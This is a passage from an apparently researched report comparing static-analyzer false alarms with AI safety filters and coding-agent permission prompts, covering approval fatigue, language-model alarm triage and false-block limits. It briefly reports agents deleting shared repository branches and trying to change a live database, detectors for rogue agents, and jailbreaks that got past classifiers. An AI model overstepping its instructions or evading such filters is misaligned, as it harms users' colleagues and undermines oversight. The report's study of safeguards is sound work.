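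Developers' own reports suggest that many prompts get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The figures for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

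Developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful with prompts. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). This difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

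These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and "without close review" doesn't mean the approval was wrong. A developer who has seen the same test command 40 times has little reason to study it again.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people examine an action depends on its possible consequences, how much they trust the agent and how much time they have. They therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A "don't ask again" button can turn one hurried approval into a permanent rule.

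### How prompts compare with bug finders' warnings

Users of static analyzers and AI safety checks get used to harmless reports, and they often switch off more than they need to. Some developers turned off whole categories of a bug finder's warnings, and Claude Code users allow every Python program to run without approval so they don't have to keep approving the same few.

Users probably stop reading permission prompts for somewhat different reasons than they ignore static analyzer warnings. Coverity's customers lost trust in a tool that kept reporting false errors, whereas a permission prompt is only a request to let the agent continue. A user can therefore trust the agent completely and still stop reading the prompts, and that trust makes them more likely to stop. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without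 close review.

Users also have to respond to prompts faster than to a bug finder's warnings. A developer can leave a warning until the next day, and many of Google's engineers never dealt with theirs, but an agent waits until somebody answers its prompt. The prompt interrupts work like a compiler error, but the user can clear it with a single keystroke. By Google's standard for checks that stop the build, a system whose interruptions are nearly all needless was always likely to fail.

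The harm from a wrong decision also differs. Ignoring a correct warning leaves the code as it was, and somebody can usually fix the bug later, but an approved command takes effect immediately and may be impossible to undo. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misunderstanding an instruction, and another that tried to change a live database. The person who approves such a command may lose some work, but colleagues and customers who never saw the prompt can lose more. Nearly all the harm from weapons-related requests would fall on other people, which is a reason for providers to use filters that users can't disable.

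Many developers seem to want protection that doesn't depend on their staying alert. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more independence, and in more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents whose actions have firm limits, are easy to observe or can be reversed. A user who wrongly approves a reversible action can still repair the damage, much as a programmer can fix a bug after ignoring the first warning about it.

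## Can false alarms be cut without giving up the guarantee?

An alarm from a sound analyzer marks a place where a proof failed. Astrée's developers removed most of their alarms by building new domains that supplied the missing proofs. This left the guarantee intact, but it took years and helped only a narrow family of programs. Easier methods remove an alarm by adding an assumption, hiding the alarm, or letting a person or another program judge it. The effect on the guarantee depends on what replaces the failed proof.

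### Assumptions and written justifications

Astrée assumes that any condition a user states in a `known_fact` directive is true, so its guarantee that no run-time error can occur depends on that condition. If the user writes `assert` instead, Astrée tries to prove the condition and raises an alarm if it can't.

Many tools also let developers *suppress* an alarm. A developer examines it, concludes that it is false, writes down why, and sets the tool to stop showing it. The analyzer's proof still covers the rest of the program, but at this place the guarantee depends on the developer's reasoning.

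Kästner and colleagues accept that people can complete a proof this way but warn that mistakes are likely, especially because false alarms can depend on one another. For example, a developer may dismiss one alarm by relying on a range that is correct only if another alarm is also false.

The risk of a wrong justification grows with the number of suppressed alarms. If one justification in 100 is wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 99% with 467 suppressed alarms, the number of alarms Airbus started with, and about 10% with 11. It therefore makes sense to improve the analysis first and write justifications only for the alarms that remain.

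*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent review every alarm from the company's own analyzer, and a different reviewer then re-examines the ones they called false. The guarantee doesn't depend on rechecking the alarms they called real, because mistaking a false alarm for a real one only wastes some time. Each round of review takes about 10 minutes per alarm, according to the five employees interviewed.

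Suppressions also become outdated. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, cite evidence that 50.8% of suppressions no longer hide any warning because the code has changed. Such a leftover suppression may hide a real vulnerability introduced later.

### Showing only new alarms, or the likeliest first

A team that starts using an analyzer on an old program can record all the existing alarms as a *baseline* and review only new ones, which keeps old false alarms from accumulating on the list. The team may also feel safe ignoring the old alarms if the program has worked for years.

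However, a change elsewhere in the code can make an old false alarm real. In the four-line program at the start of this report, y was a copy of the sensor reading x, and interval analysis raised a false alarm about dividing by x − y + 1. If the team adds that alarm to its baseline and somebody later makes y a reading from a second sensor, the division can fail. The analyzer still computes the same ranges and raises the same alarm on the unchanged line, so the baseline hides it from the team.

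The remaining guarantee is that the analyzer will report any error of the covered kinds that occurs at a place with no old alarm. A team could keep more of the guarantee by removing an alarm from the baseline whenever code that affects it changes. But in a program whose parts are closely connected, this would bring back many old alarms.

Ranking keeps every alarm but lists the most probable errors first. According to Chou, Coverity did this. The full list is as sound as before, but people may not read all of it. Suppose an analyzer raises 1,000 alarms, 50 of them real, and the ranking puts 45 of the real ones among the first 200. Someone who stops there sees a false-alarm rate of 78% instead of 95%, but misses five real errors. Anyone who wants a proof has to read the other 800 alarms as well.

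### Documented exceptions

Some programming language features are so hard to analyze that treating them soundly makes the results useless. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs text as code. If the analyzer can't determine the text, it has to allow for the code doing almost anything, and can then prove very little about the rest of the program. Many analyzers instead treat `eval` as if it did nothing unless they can work out the text.

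*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits and colleagues, 2015) proposed the word *soundy* for an analysis that covers all possible behaviours of most language features but deliberately omits some behaviours of a few difficult ones. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic tool for analyzing whole programs without such deliberate omissions. They wanted researchers to state the omissions clearly and measure their consequences, instead of mentioning them in passing or not at all.

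Twelve years earlier, Astrée had proved the A340's flight-control software free of run-time errors. It avoids the problem by restricting the programs it accepts, while a soundy analyzer accepts far more programs but ignores some of what they can do.

A list of exceptions is informative only if readers know how often the exceptions matter. Livshits and colleagues point out that very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, so readers may learn little about a typical program from a guarantee that excludes it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) describes itself as the first systematic effort to document and evaluate one analyzer's exceptions. Designers had been making these trade-offs for years without good data on how the trade-offs affected the results.

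### The opposite guarantee: every report is a real error

*Incorrectness Logic* (O'Hearn, 2020) develops the theory of the opposite guarantee, with rules for proving that a program has an error. Let P again be the set of states a program can reach and A the set an analysis computes. A sound analysis ensures that A contains P, whereas an analysis based on incorrectness logic ensures that P contains A, so any unsafe state in A is a real error.

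In the two-sensor version of the four-line program, such an analysis could pick the readings x = 0 and y = 1, calculate that z is −1, and report the division by zero. In the one-sensor version, no reading makes z equal to −1, so there is nothing to report. Interval analysis had to raise an alarm for both versions.

The disadvantage is that the analysis can miss errors. O'Hearn's summary, included in Bruni and Gori's lecture slides *Program analysis* (2024), is that an analysis must keep every path to prove a program correct but may drop information along each one, whereas to prove that the program has an error, it may drop some paths but must keep the information along the rest. One example in the slides is a loop that adds 1 to x any number of times, followed by an error if x is 242. An analyzer that follows only the first ten passes through the loop misses the error.

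The motive was practical, since false positives undermine a tool's credibility in the setting Bruni and Gori describe, which has more than 100,000 code changes a week. One of their design principles is "do not spam the developers!" Under certain assumptions, a tool can meet this principle with a theorem that it reports no false positives.

An AI filter with this guarantee would refuse only requests it could prove harmful, so its false-block rate would be zero. But an attacker could get through with any harmful request that the filter couldn't prove harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of harm on which to base such a proof. The idea is more promising for coding agents, where some rules are exact. For example, a checker could block a command only if it can prove that the command deletes files outside the project folder.

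A filter could also combine the two guarantees by passing what it can prove harmless, refusing what it can prove harmful, and sending everything else to a person or a less capable model. This wouldn't reduce the number of undecided requests, but users would know that an outright refusal was correct.

### Sorting alarms with language models

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models can dismiss false alarms in place of developers. The model receives an alarm and the relevant code, then classifies the alarm as real or false. The developer no longer sees the alarms classified as false.

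Du and colleagues tested this on 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, of which 328 were false and 105 real. The most effective system, LLM4PFA, uses conventional static analysis to work out the conditions under which the program could reach the error, and a language model to judge whether they can all be true together. With Claude Opus 4, it reduced the share of alarms that were false from 76% to 17%, which is within Coverity's target for stable checkers. It also wrongly dismissed 12% of the real alarms, about 13 of the 105.

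Xiong and Zhang tested *agents*, language models that can open other files and gather evidence over several steps. Their data included 50 alarms from real Java projects and 50 from C and C++ projects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 alarms from Android's version of the Linux kernel, including 40 confirmed bugs.

| Study | System and model | False alarms removed | Real errors lost |
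|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| Du and colleagues | LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java | OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | 39% | 0% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 93% | 67% |
| Xiong and Zhang, C and C++ | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 4% |
| Li and colleagues | BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 79% | 35% |
| Li and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 78% | 45% |
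| Li and colleagues | Codex, told to avoid misses | 77% | 28% |

(The losses for Xiong and Zhang follow from the rates they report.)

The samples are small. The 4% in the fifth row is one real error out of 28, and a single annotator labelled nearly all the Java alarms. The results vary too much to give a typical loss rate. Still, the only system in the table that lost no real errors also removed the fewest false alarms. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, much later than the models in the Tencent study, yet it lost a larger share of the real errors, possibly because kernel code is harder to judge.

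Telling the model to be careful had a limited effect. When Li and colleagues instructed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to prioritize avoiding misses, it wrongly dismissed 11 of the 40 real bugs, down from 18. It still removed 123 false alarms, one fewer than before.

Accuracy figures can hide these losses. An older classifier called LineVul was 76% accurate on the Tencent alarms because it labelled every one as false. The systems Du and colleagues measured took less than two minutes and cost at most 12 cents per alarm, while Tencent's employees needed 10 to 20 minutes. Du and colleagues conclude that a model could replace at least one round of human review. But if it replaced the second look at dismissed alarms, Tencent would lose its main protection against wrong dismissals.

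Some designers protect against technical failures. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a sorter that keeps a whole batch of alarms if the language model doesn't respond or returns an answer the program can't read. This prevents a crash from hiding real errors, but a well-formed wrong answer can still hide them.

### What sorting does to a proof

Suppose a sound analyzer raises 100 alarms, 5 of them real, and a sorter removes 90% of the false alarms and 2% of the real ones. On average, 9.5 false alarms and 4.9 real ones remain, so the new false-alarm share is

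9.5 / (9.5 + 4.9) = 66%,

compared with 95% before. The developers have about 14 alarms to examine instead of 100, and a loss of 2% is better than nearly every result in the table.

The combined tool is still unsound. If the sorter's mistakes are independent, the chance that all five real alarms survive is 0.98^5, or about 90%. In the other 10% of cases, at least one error remains even after the developers fix everything on their list. They can't tell from the list which case they are in, so they can no longer claim a proof.

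To get the proof back, someone would have to examine the set of about 86 alarms that the sorter removed. At ten minutes each, that would take about 14 hours, and on average only one such set in ten would contain a real error. A team that needs a proof can therefore use the sorter to rank the alarms rather than remove them, fix the likely errors first and check the rest before release, though a team that only wants to find bugs will probably never look at the rest.

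### Using a language model to prepare the analysis

Li and colleagues built EVIDENT, a system that uses a language model but leaves every decision about whether an alarm is false to Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyzer based on abstract interpretation. Eva can be very precise, but not on a program as large as the Linux kernel. The language model therefore writes a *harness*, a small C program that sets up the conditions for running the code around one alarm. EVIDENT removes the alarm only if Eva proves that the error can't occur in the harness.

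One example shows why a convincing explanation isn't enough to dismiss an alarm. A piece of kernel code checks that a user-supplied number is at most 16, then uses it as the limit of a loop that fills a 16-element array. An earlier filter based on a language model had dismissed the alarm about this code, and so had human reviewers. But the number is a 64-bit integer and can be negative. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check and becomes 17 when the program stores it in 32 bits, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

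A language model could make the same mistake in a harness by limiting the input to values from 0 to 16. Eva would then correctly prove the harness safe, but the proof wouldn't apply to the kernel. EVIDENT therefore requires numeric inputs to cover every value their type allows. It also checks that the analysis reaches the line with the alarm without skipping steps the original tool reported on the way there.

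| Version of EVIDENT, with GPT-5.5 | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs lost, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| Full input ranges, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| Full ranges and checks, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| Full ranges and checks, and Eva decides | 102 | 0 |

Giving the final decision back to the model made the results worse in both columns, even though its input included Eva's output. In three of the four cases where the model overrode Eva and missed a bug, its reasoning was wrong about how C handles integers.

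The complete system lost no bugs with any of the four language models Li and colleagues tried, but this doesn't mean that it is sound. Its checks catch the kinds of harness error the developers had seen, and the developers acknowledge that other kinds could get through. Losing none of 40 bugs is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. The rate on new code may be higher, because the developers designed the checks using the same 200 alarms, although with harnesses from a different model. For the kernel as a whole, the evidence that EVIDENT loses no real errors is therefore statistical.

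EVIDENT is still considerably better than relying on a model's opinion, because for every alarm it removes, it leaves a harness and an analysis result that anyone can inspect and rerun. With GPT-5.5, it costs about 50 cents per alarm and takes around ten minutes.

### Which methods keep a filter's proof?

A certified filter can use most of these methods on the requests it would otherwise refuse.

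| Method | When a flagged request passes | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A second, more precise proof | The second method proves what the first could not | The full proof |
| A second classifier without a proof | The classifier judges it harmless | A statistical claim about the whole system |
| Human review | A reviewer approves it | A proof for requests that pass without review, and human judgement for the rest |
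| Exemption for verified users | The user has permission | A proof for everyone else, and an assumption about the exempt users |
| A narrower protected set | The proof succeeds for the smaller set | A full proof of a weaker claim |

A second proof is the only method in the table that cuts false alarms without weakening the guarantee. It is also practical if few requests need it. Suppose the precise method takes 100 times as much computation as the fast one, and the fast one proves 90% of requests safe. If the precise method runs only on the other 10%, the average request takes 11 times as much computation as with the fast method alone. But a second proof can remove only false alarms that come from loose bounds, and no precise method yet works on classifiers as large as those that protect language models.

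Anthropic's two-stage filters use a second classifier instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second classifier removed most of the false blocks but also increased misses. If the first stage of such a system were certified, the certificate would not cover requests that the second stage let through.

Human review of a flagged request resembles a written justification for an alarm, but it is harder because an attacker writes the request to look harmless, while nobody wrote the Airbus code to mislead the engineers who examined its alarms. A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because the same disguise may deceive both. Review is also too slow for most conversations, though it is practical for an agent's occasional high-stakes action.

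Exempting verified users is similar to writing `known_fact` in Astrée. The exemption relies on a vetted biologist having good intentions and nobody else using the account. A stolen account produces no alarm, just as a wrong sensor range produces none in Astrée. The provider can limit the damage by exempting users only from the rules that affect their work.

Narrowing the protected set lets the Minecraft question pass, but the proof then covers fewer attacks. The certificate is still correct as long as the provider states the smaller set. As with `eval`, readers also need to know how many real attacks fall outside that set.

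Baselines and rankings are of little use to a filter, because it has to decide on each request as it arrives and can't leave the doubtful ones until later. Suppression has a closer equivalent, in which reviewers allow the exact text of a harmless request that the filter keeps refusing. This weakens the guarantee only for that text. Allowing every request that contains a certain phrase would be much riskier, because attackers could add the phrase to theirs.

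### How much weaker is a statistical claim?

A provider can test a filter on a random sample of harmful requests. If the filter stops all of them, a sample of 299 is enough to claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such requests. To claim that it misses fewer than 0.1%, the provider needs a sample of about 3,000.

A statistical claim holds only for requests like those in the sample, and attackers can choose different ones and try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If a certificate covers every input in the protected set, repeated attempts within that set can't succeed unless the classifier was wrong about the original request. Replacing a proof with a statistical claim therefore matters more for a filter under attack than for a tool that looks for accidental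 bugs.

### Is a sound tool better if people don't use it?

Supporters of soundness argue that no safety claim can rest on an unsound tool. Kästner and colleagues say the main defect of unsound tools is that they may stop finding bugs while many remain. Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, argues that false alarms do less damage than missed errors and concludes, "Soundness, in other words, is essential." But he accepts exceptions in practice, because developers build analyzers step by step and may not cover the hardest language features at first.

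Livshits and colleagues reply that most uses of program analysis, including finding bugs and helping programmers navigate code, don't require soundness. They say that treating every language feature soundly usually makes an analysis too imprecise to be useful. Some companies' behavior supports this view. They paid for sound analyzers but fixed only the definite errors, so they never obtained the guarantee.

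Sorting alarms can help a lot when time is short. Suppose a sound analyzer raises 1,000 alarms, 50 of them real, and a team has time to examine 150. If the team picks them at random, it will find seven or eight real errors. Sorting at the rates in the earlier example leaves about 144 alarms, so the team can examine them all and find 49 real errors. The unsound combination makes this program much safer, but with either approach the team cannot say that no errors remain.

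This argument is weaker for filters, because a filter blocks requests whether or not anyone has time to examine them. A strict filter fails to protect people mainly when the provider switches it off or when users move to a model with weaker safeguards. Either could happen if the filter refuses too much, so a provider may have good reason to add an uncertified second stage. The provider can then publish a measured miss rate for the whole system but can't call it certified.

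## What false-alarm limits does this experience suggest for certified AI filters?

Software companies usually limit the share of reports that are false. Google allows 10% in code review, by its own measure, and *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* puts the point where people start to ignore a tool at about 30%. AI providers publish a different figure, the share of requests or conversations that their filters block. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests does not necessarily meet Google's limit, even though 0.05% is 200 times smaller than 10%, because Google's figure is a share of reports and the filter's is a share of harmless requests.

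### Converting the software limits

The conversion uses the same formula as for a sound analyzer, with one addition. A filter misses some harmful requests, so d stands for the share that it catches. With p as the share of requests that are harmful and f as the false-block rate,

false-alarm share = f(1 − p) / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Assume that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and that the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The 1 in 10,000 is purely an assumption, but the 95% has some support from an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, in which Anthropic's classifiers for chemical weapons refused more than 95% of the held-back jailbreak attempts.

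If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them, a false-block rate of 0.05% means it also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless requests. About 84% of its 595 flags are therefore false.

To find the false-block rate that gives a chosen false-alarm share s, turn the formula round:

f = s/(1 − s) × dp/(1 − p).

If at most 30% of flags may be false, the filter can flag about 41 harmless requests, or about 0.004% of them, alongside the 95 it flags correctly. If the limit is 10%, it can flag about 11, or 0.001%.

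| False-block rate | False flags per million requests | Correct flags | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 95 | 98% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 84% |
| About 0.004% | 41 | 95 | 30% |
| About 0.001% | 11 | 95 | 10% |

A filter with a false-block rate of 0.05% would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 12 to reach Coverity's 30%, and by a factor of about 47 to meet Google's 10%.

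Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's two-stage system, counting all queries, including any harmful ones. On the same assumptions, 95 of its 500 flags per million queries would be correct and the other 405 (81%) would be false.

All these results depend heavily on the base rate. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a false-block rate of 0.05% would make 34% of the flags false. If only 1 in 100,000 were harmful, 98% would be false. *StepShield* (2026), which tests ways of detecting AI agents that go beyond their instructions, shows how much a high base rate helps. Its best detector caught 95.4% of the rogue behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest, more than 100 times the rate in the example. But 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, so about 60% of the alerts were correct. If 1 case in 10,000 were rogue, 99.8% of the same detector's alerts would be false.

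Intrusion detection systems, which search a network's records for signs of a break-in, had this problem before AI filters did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation that produces a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the system catches all 20, a false-alarm rate of 1 per 100,000 records makes a third of the alarms false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system much more than its ability to detect attacks. He also believed that a security officer who saw too many false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, but he had no measurements of this.

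People in the field also easily confuse the ratios. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found researchers using "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, the share of alarms that are false, and the share of attacks that the system misses. One survey compared systems in a single table although their rates were calculated differently. A percentage limit for AI filters is meaningless without a defined denominator.

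### What reviewers and users see

The false-alarm share matters to reviewers because at 84%, about five out of six cases they examine are a waste of time. Harmless users notice only the false-block rate, and at 0.05% the filter blocks 1 in 2,000 of their requests. The limits from Coverity and Google's code review therefore apply to filters only where people examine the flags, and can't be used to estimate how many refusals users will tolerate.

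Users do notice repetition. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n harmless requests is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| False-block rate | At least one false block in 100 checks | In 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 32% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

(Anthropic measured its 0.38 points per conversation, so the first row applies to 100 conversations rather than 100 messages.)

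A regular user of a chat service may make 100 requests in a week or two. If a filter checks every action a coding agent takes, one long task can involve 100 checks, and a single false block may stop the whole task.

In practice, false blocks aren't independent, because they fall mostly on people who work in certain fields. Anthropic's classifiers added 3.4 percentage points to the refusal rate on chemistry-related queries. At that rate, someone who asks 100 chemistry questions has a 97% chance of at least one extra refusal. Most other users have a lower chance than the table gives. A provider can therefore meet a limit on the average rate with a filter that makes its model nearly useless to chemists.

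### Limits that researchers and AI companies already use

Security researchers sometimes limit the number of false alarms instead of the percentage. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares systems by the share of attacks they find with at most 10 false alarms a day. This suits human reviewers, who can examine only a limited number of cases regardless of the network's size.

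Erbacher calculated what happens without such a limit on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million data packets an hour. A detector that raises a false alarm on 0.37% of those packets produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can examine 12 an hour, each shift needs about 37,000 analysts. The calculation exaggerates the problem, since a real tool would group related packets into one alarm, but a rate well below 1% can still be far too high.

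AI providers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Under the earlier assumptions, a service with a million requests a day and a false-block rate of 0.05% would produce 595 flags a day. Reviewing them at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour would take about 50 hours, a day's work for six or seven people. A provider with 100 million requests a day would need more than 600 reviewers.

AI companies' own false-alarm limits mostly concern blocking. Sharma and colleagues say any practical safeguard needs a low false-positive rate to avoid frustrating legitimate users, but they don't attach a number to that requirement. Before Cunningham and colleagues compared how well several classifiers resisted attacks, they set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Using the same rate makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't measure what users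 tolerate.

Google DeepMind's published method has no fixed false-alarm limit. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose its threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks 2. The method therefore allows the probe to block security professionals fairly often, as long as it rarely blocks other users.

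The statistically certified filter in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) reverses the priorities by limiting missed attacks first. The filter is an ordinary language model, and the operator sets the highest acceptable miss rate. The method tests different sets of instructions for the model on a sample of attacks, keeps those it can certify at that miss rate, and picks the one that passes the most harmless requests. The limit on misses then holds with a chosen probability for future requests of the same kind.

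This method does not cap the false-block rate. If no instructions meet the limit on misses, the method returns none, but instructions that do meet it may still block a large share of harmless requests. Jawad and colleagues prove only that the chosen filter's pass rate is close to that of the best certified candidate. With 10 candidates, 1,000 harmless test requests and a 5% chance of error, the two rates are guaranteed only to be within about 11 percentage points of each other, which is far too coarse for a false-block limit of 0.05%.

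| Source | Limit on false alarms | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Axelsson | About 0.001% of events | Alerts a security officer |
| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | 10 a day | Alerts analysts |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.1% of WildChat conversations | Blocks |
| Kramár and colleagues | None, but a heavy weight on ordinary traffic | Detects misuse |
| Jawad and colleagues | None, only a limit on misses | Blocks |

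None of these limits comes from a standards body. For a service with a million requests a day, 10 false alarms a day is a rate of 0.001%, which matches Axelsson's limit and Google's 10% after conversion. The figures match by coincidence, because the result depends on the assumed traffic and base rate, but they suggest that limits for human reviewers are much stricter than the rates AI companies report for blocking.

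### A limit for each role

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after the filter fails to prove a request harmless. The limits below are based on the precedents and calculations above, plus a few judgment calls.

Some proofs need to succeed only once, before release. For example, a team might want to prove that the program checking a coding agent's commands never allows one that deletes files outside the project folder. The limit for such a proof is zero unexplained alarms, because even one leaves it incomplete. Alarms that the team resolves before then only add work. Astrée is a strong precedent, since the limit follows from the purpose of the proof and Airbus engineers reached it on real software. However, the precedent applies only to properties that someone can define exactly, which rules out "this request is harmful".

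At most about 30% of the alerts sent to reviewers should be false, which means a false-block rate of about 0.004% at the assumed base rate, and there should be no more alerts than the reviewers have time to examine. The precedents for these limits are Coverity, Google's code review and Axelsson's security officer. They are moderately strong evidence of what companies have found workable, but none of the numbers comes from an experiment. A reviewer whose job is to look for people building weapons may also tolerate more false alarms than a programmer who has other work to do.

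A provider can reduce false alerts without changing the filter by alerting a reviewer only when an account has at least two flags in 100 requests. If each harmless request has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, this lowers the share of harmless accounts that cause an alert from 4.9% to 0.12%. But a chemist whose requests trigger the filter 3.4% of the time would still have an 86% chance of causing an alert. An attacker who needs only one answer may also never get a second flag.

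A language model could also sort the alerts first. In one simulated test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day and kept all 25 detected attacks. In several other designs, however, the language model reduced false alarms only by also dismissing real attacks, which lowered the share of attacks found from 53% to between 30% and 41%.

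The false-alarm limit can be higher when a blocked request goes to a less capable model, because the user loses less than with a refusal. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself in a set of difficult tasks for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% where its safeguards diverted responses to Claude Opus 4.8. If a refusal counts as a failure, fallback lowers the pass rate by 5.2 percentage points and a refusal lowers it by 22.8. This would justify a limit about four times as high as for a refusal, although the comparison is rough because the two groups of tasks were different.

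The closest software precedent for fallback is a compiler that keeps a run-time check whenever a proof fails. The program runs slightly slower, and programmers accept this even when 5% to 15% of the proofs fail. The closest AI precedent is the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* described the safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and tuned first for robustness. Both precedents only weakly support any particular false-alarm limit. A slower program still does everything its programmer wanted, whereas a biologist whose request triggers the fallback gets a worse answer. Anthropic also narrowed its biology filter within two months.

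From the user's point of view, a refusal without fallback needs the strictest false-alarm limit of any check on live requests. Google's limit for checks that block a build is zero, but a filter based on a trained classifier can't guarantee that for unseen requests. The limit can instead be calculated with the repetition formula. If no more than 1 in 20 harmless users should get a false block in 100 requests, the false-block rate can be at most about 0.05%. For an agent that makes 1,000 checked actions in one task, the same standard gives 0.005%. Google's policy is good evidence that a blocking check needs a stricter standard than an advisory one, but it gives little support for these particular values, which depend on choosing 1 in 20 as the target.

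| What happens to an unproven case | Suggested limit | Closest precedent | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves a proof before release incomplete | No unexplained alarms | Astrée at Airbus | Strong, for exactly defined properties |
| A reviewer gets an alert | 30% of alerts, or about 0.004% of harmless requests, and no more alerts than people can examine | Coverity, Google's code review | Moderate |
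| A less capable model answers | About 0.2% of harmless requests | Compilers that keep run-time checks, Fable 5 | Weak |
| The user gets a refusal | About 0.05% of harmless requests, or 0.005% for long agent tasks | Google's compiler checks | Moderate for a strict limit, weak for the number |

The 0.004% limit is meant to save reviewers' attention and the 0.05% limit on refusals is meant to avoid disrupting users' work, so the lower figure is not necessarily the stricter limit. A provider that refuses requests and has people review every refusal has to meet both.

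Anthropic's two-stage system shows that a filter without a certificate can meet the suggested false-alarm limit of 0.05%, but certified filters are far from it. Erase-and-check, the method with the best-known certified result for language models, wrongly refused 3% of harmless prompts. That is 60 times the suggested limit and 15 times the looser limit for filters with a fallback. At a 3% rate, a harmless user has a 95% chance of at least one refusal in 100 requests.

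For both kinds of block, the provider should measure the false-alarm rate separately for groups such as chemists, nurses and security engineers, not just on average. If the filter can't meet the limit for one of these groups, verified access can at least let its members continue their work.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A user whose harmless request is refused often has nothing to fix. Someone who asks about natural selection in giraffes has made no mistake and may have no other way to ask. A programmer, by contrast, can change a declaration to satisfy Java's type checker, and Sadowski and colleagues want Google's blocking checks to suggest a fix whenever possible. Programmers' tolerance of type checkers is therefore a poor argument for tolerating frequent refusals, unless the provider offers a substitute for a fix, such as a fallback or a quick appeal.

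Users can't switch off a provider's filter, but they can leave for another model, and the filter can't prevent misuse of that model. They can also reword a blocked request, which takes a harmless user only a minute if it works. But a certified filter resists small changes of wording, so rewording may fail for harmless users as well as for attackers. This is a reason to set a lower false-alarm limit for a certified filter than for an ordinary one.

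Astrée also had the advantage of analyzing a fixed program. Once the Airbus engineers had removed the cause of an alarm, it did not return unless somebody changed the program or the analysis. A filter keeps receiving new requests, so nobody can eliminate all its false alarms one by one. A limit for live requests therefore has to cap the false-alarm rate, and the provider has to keep measuring that rate as users and topics change.

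To claim with 95% confidence that the false-block rate is below 0.05%, a provider must test about 6,000 randomly chosen harmless requests and find no false blocks. The sample rises to about 60,000 for a rate below 0.005% and about 300,000 for 0.001%. A large service can do this because harmless requests are plentiful and people have to examine only those that the filter flags.

Unlike Astrée, a filter also has to withstand attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's system. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the filter.

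Intrusion detection is a closer precedent in that it also faces attackers, and Axelsson still found that false alarms were the main limit there. Some disguises also give attackers less accurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two that split up a request and obscure the answer, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

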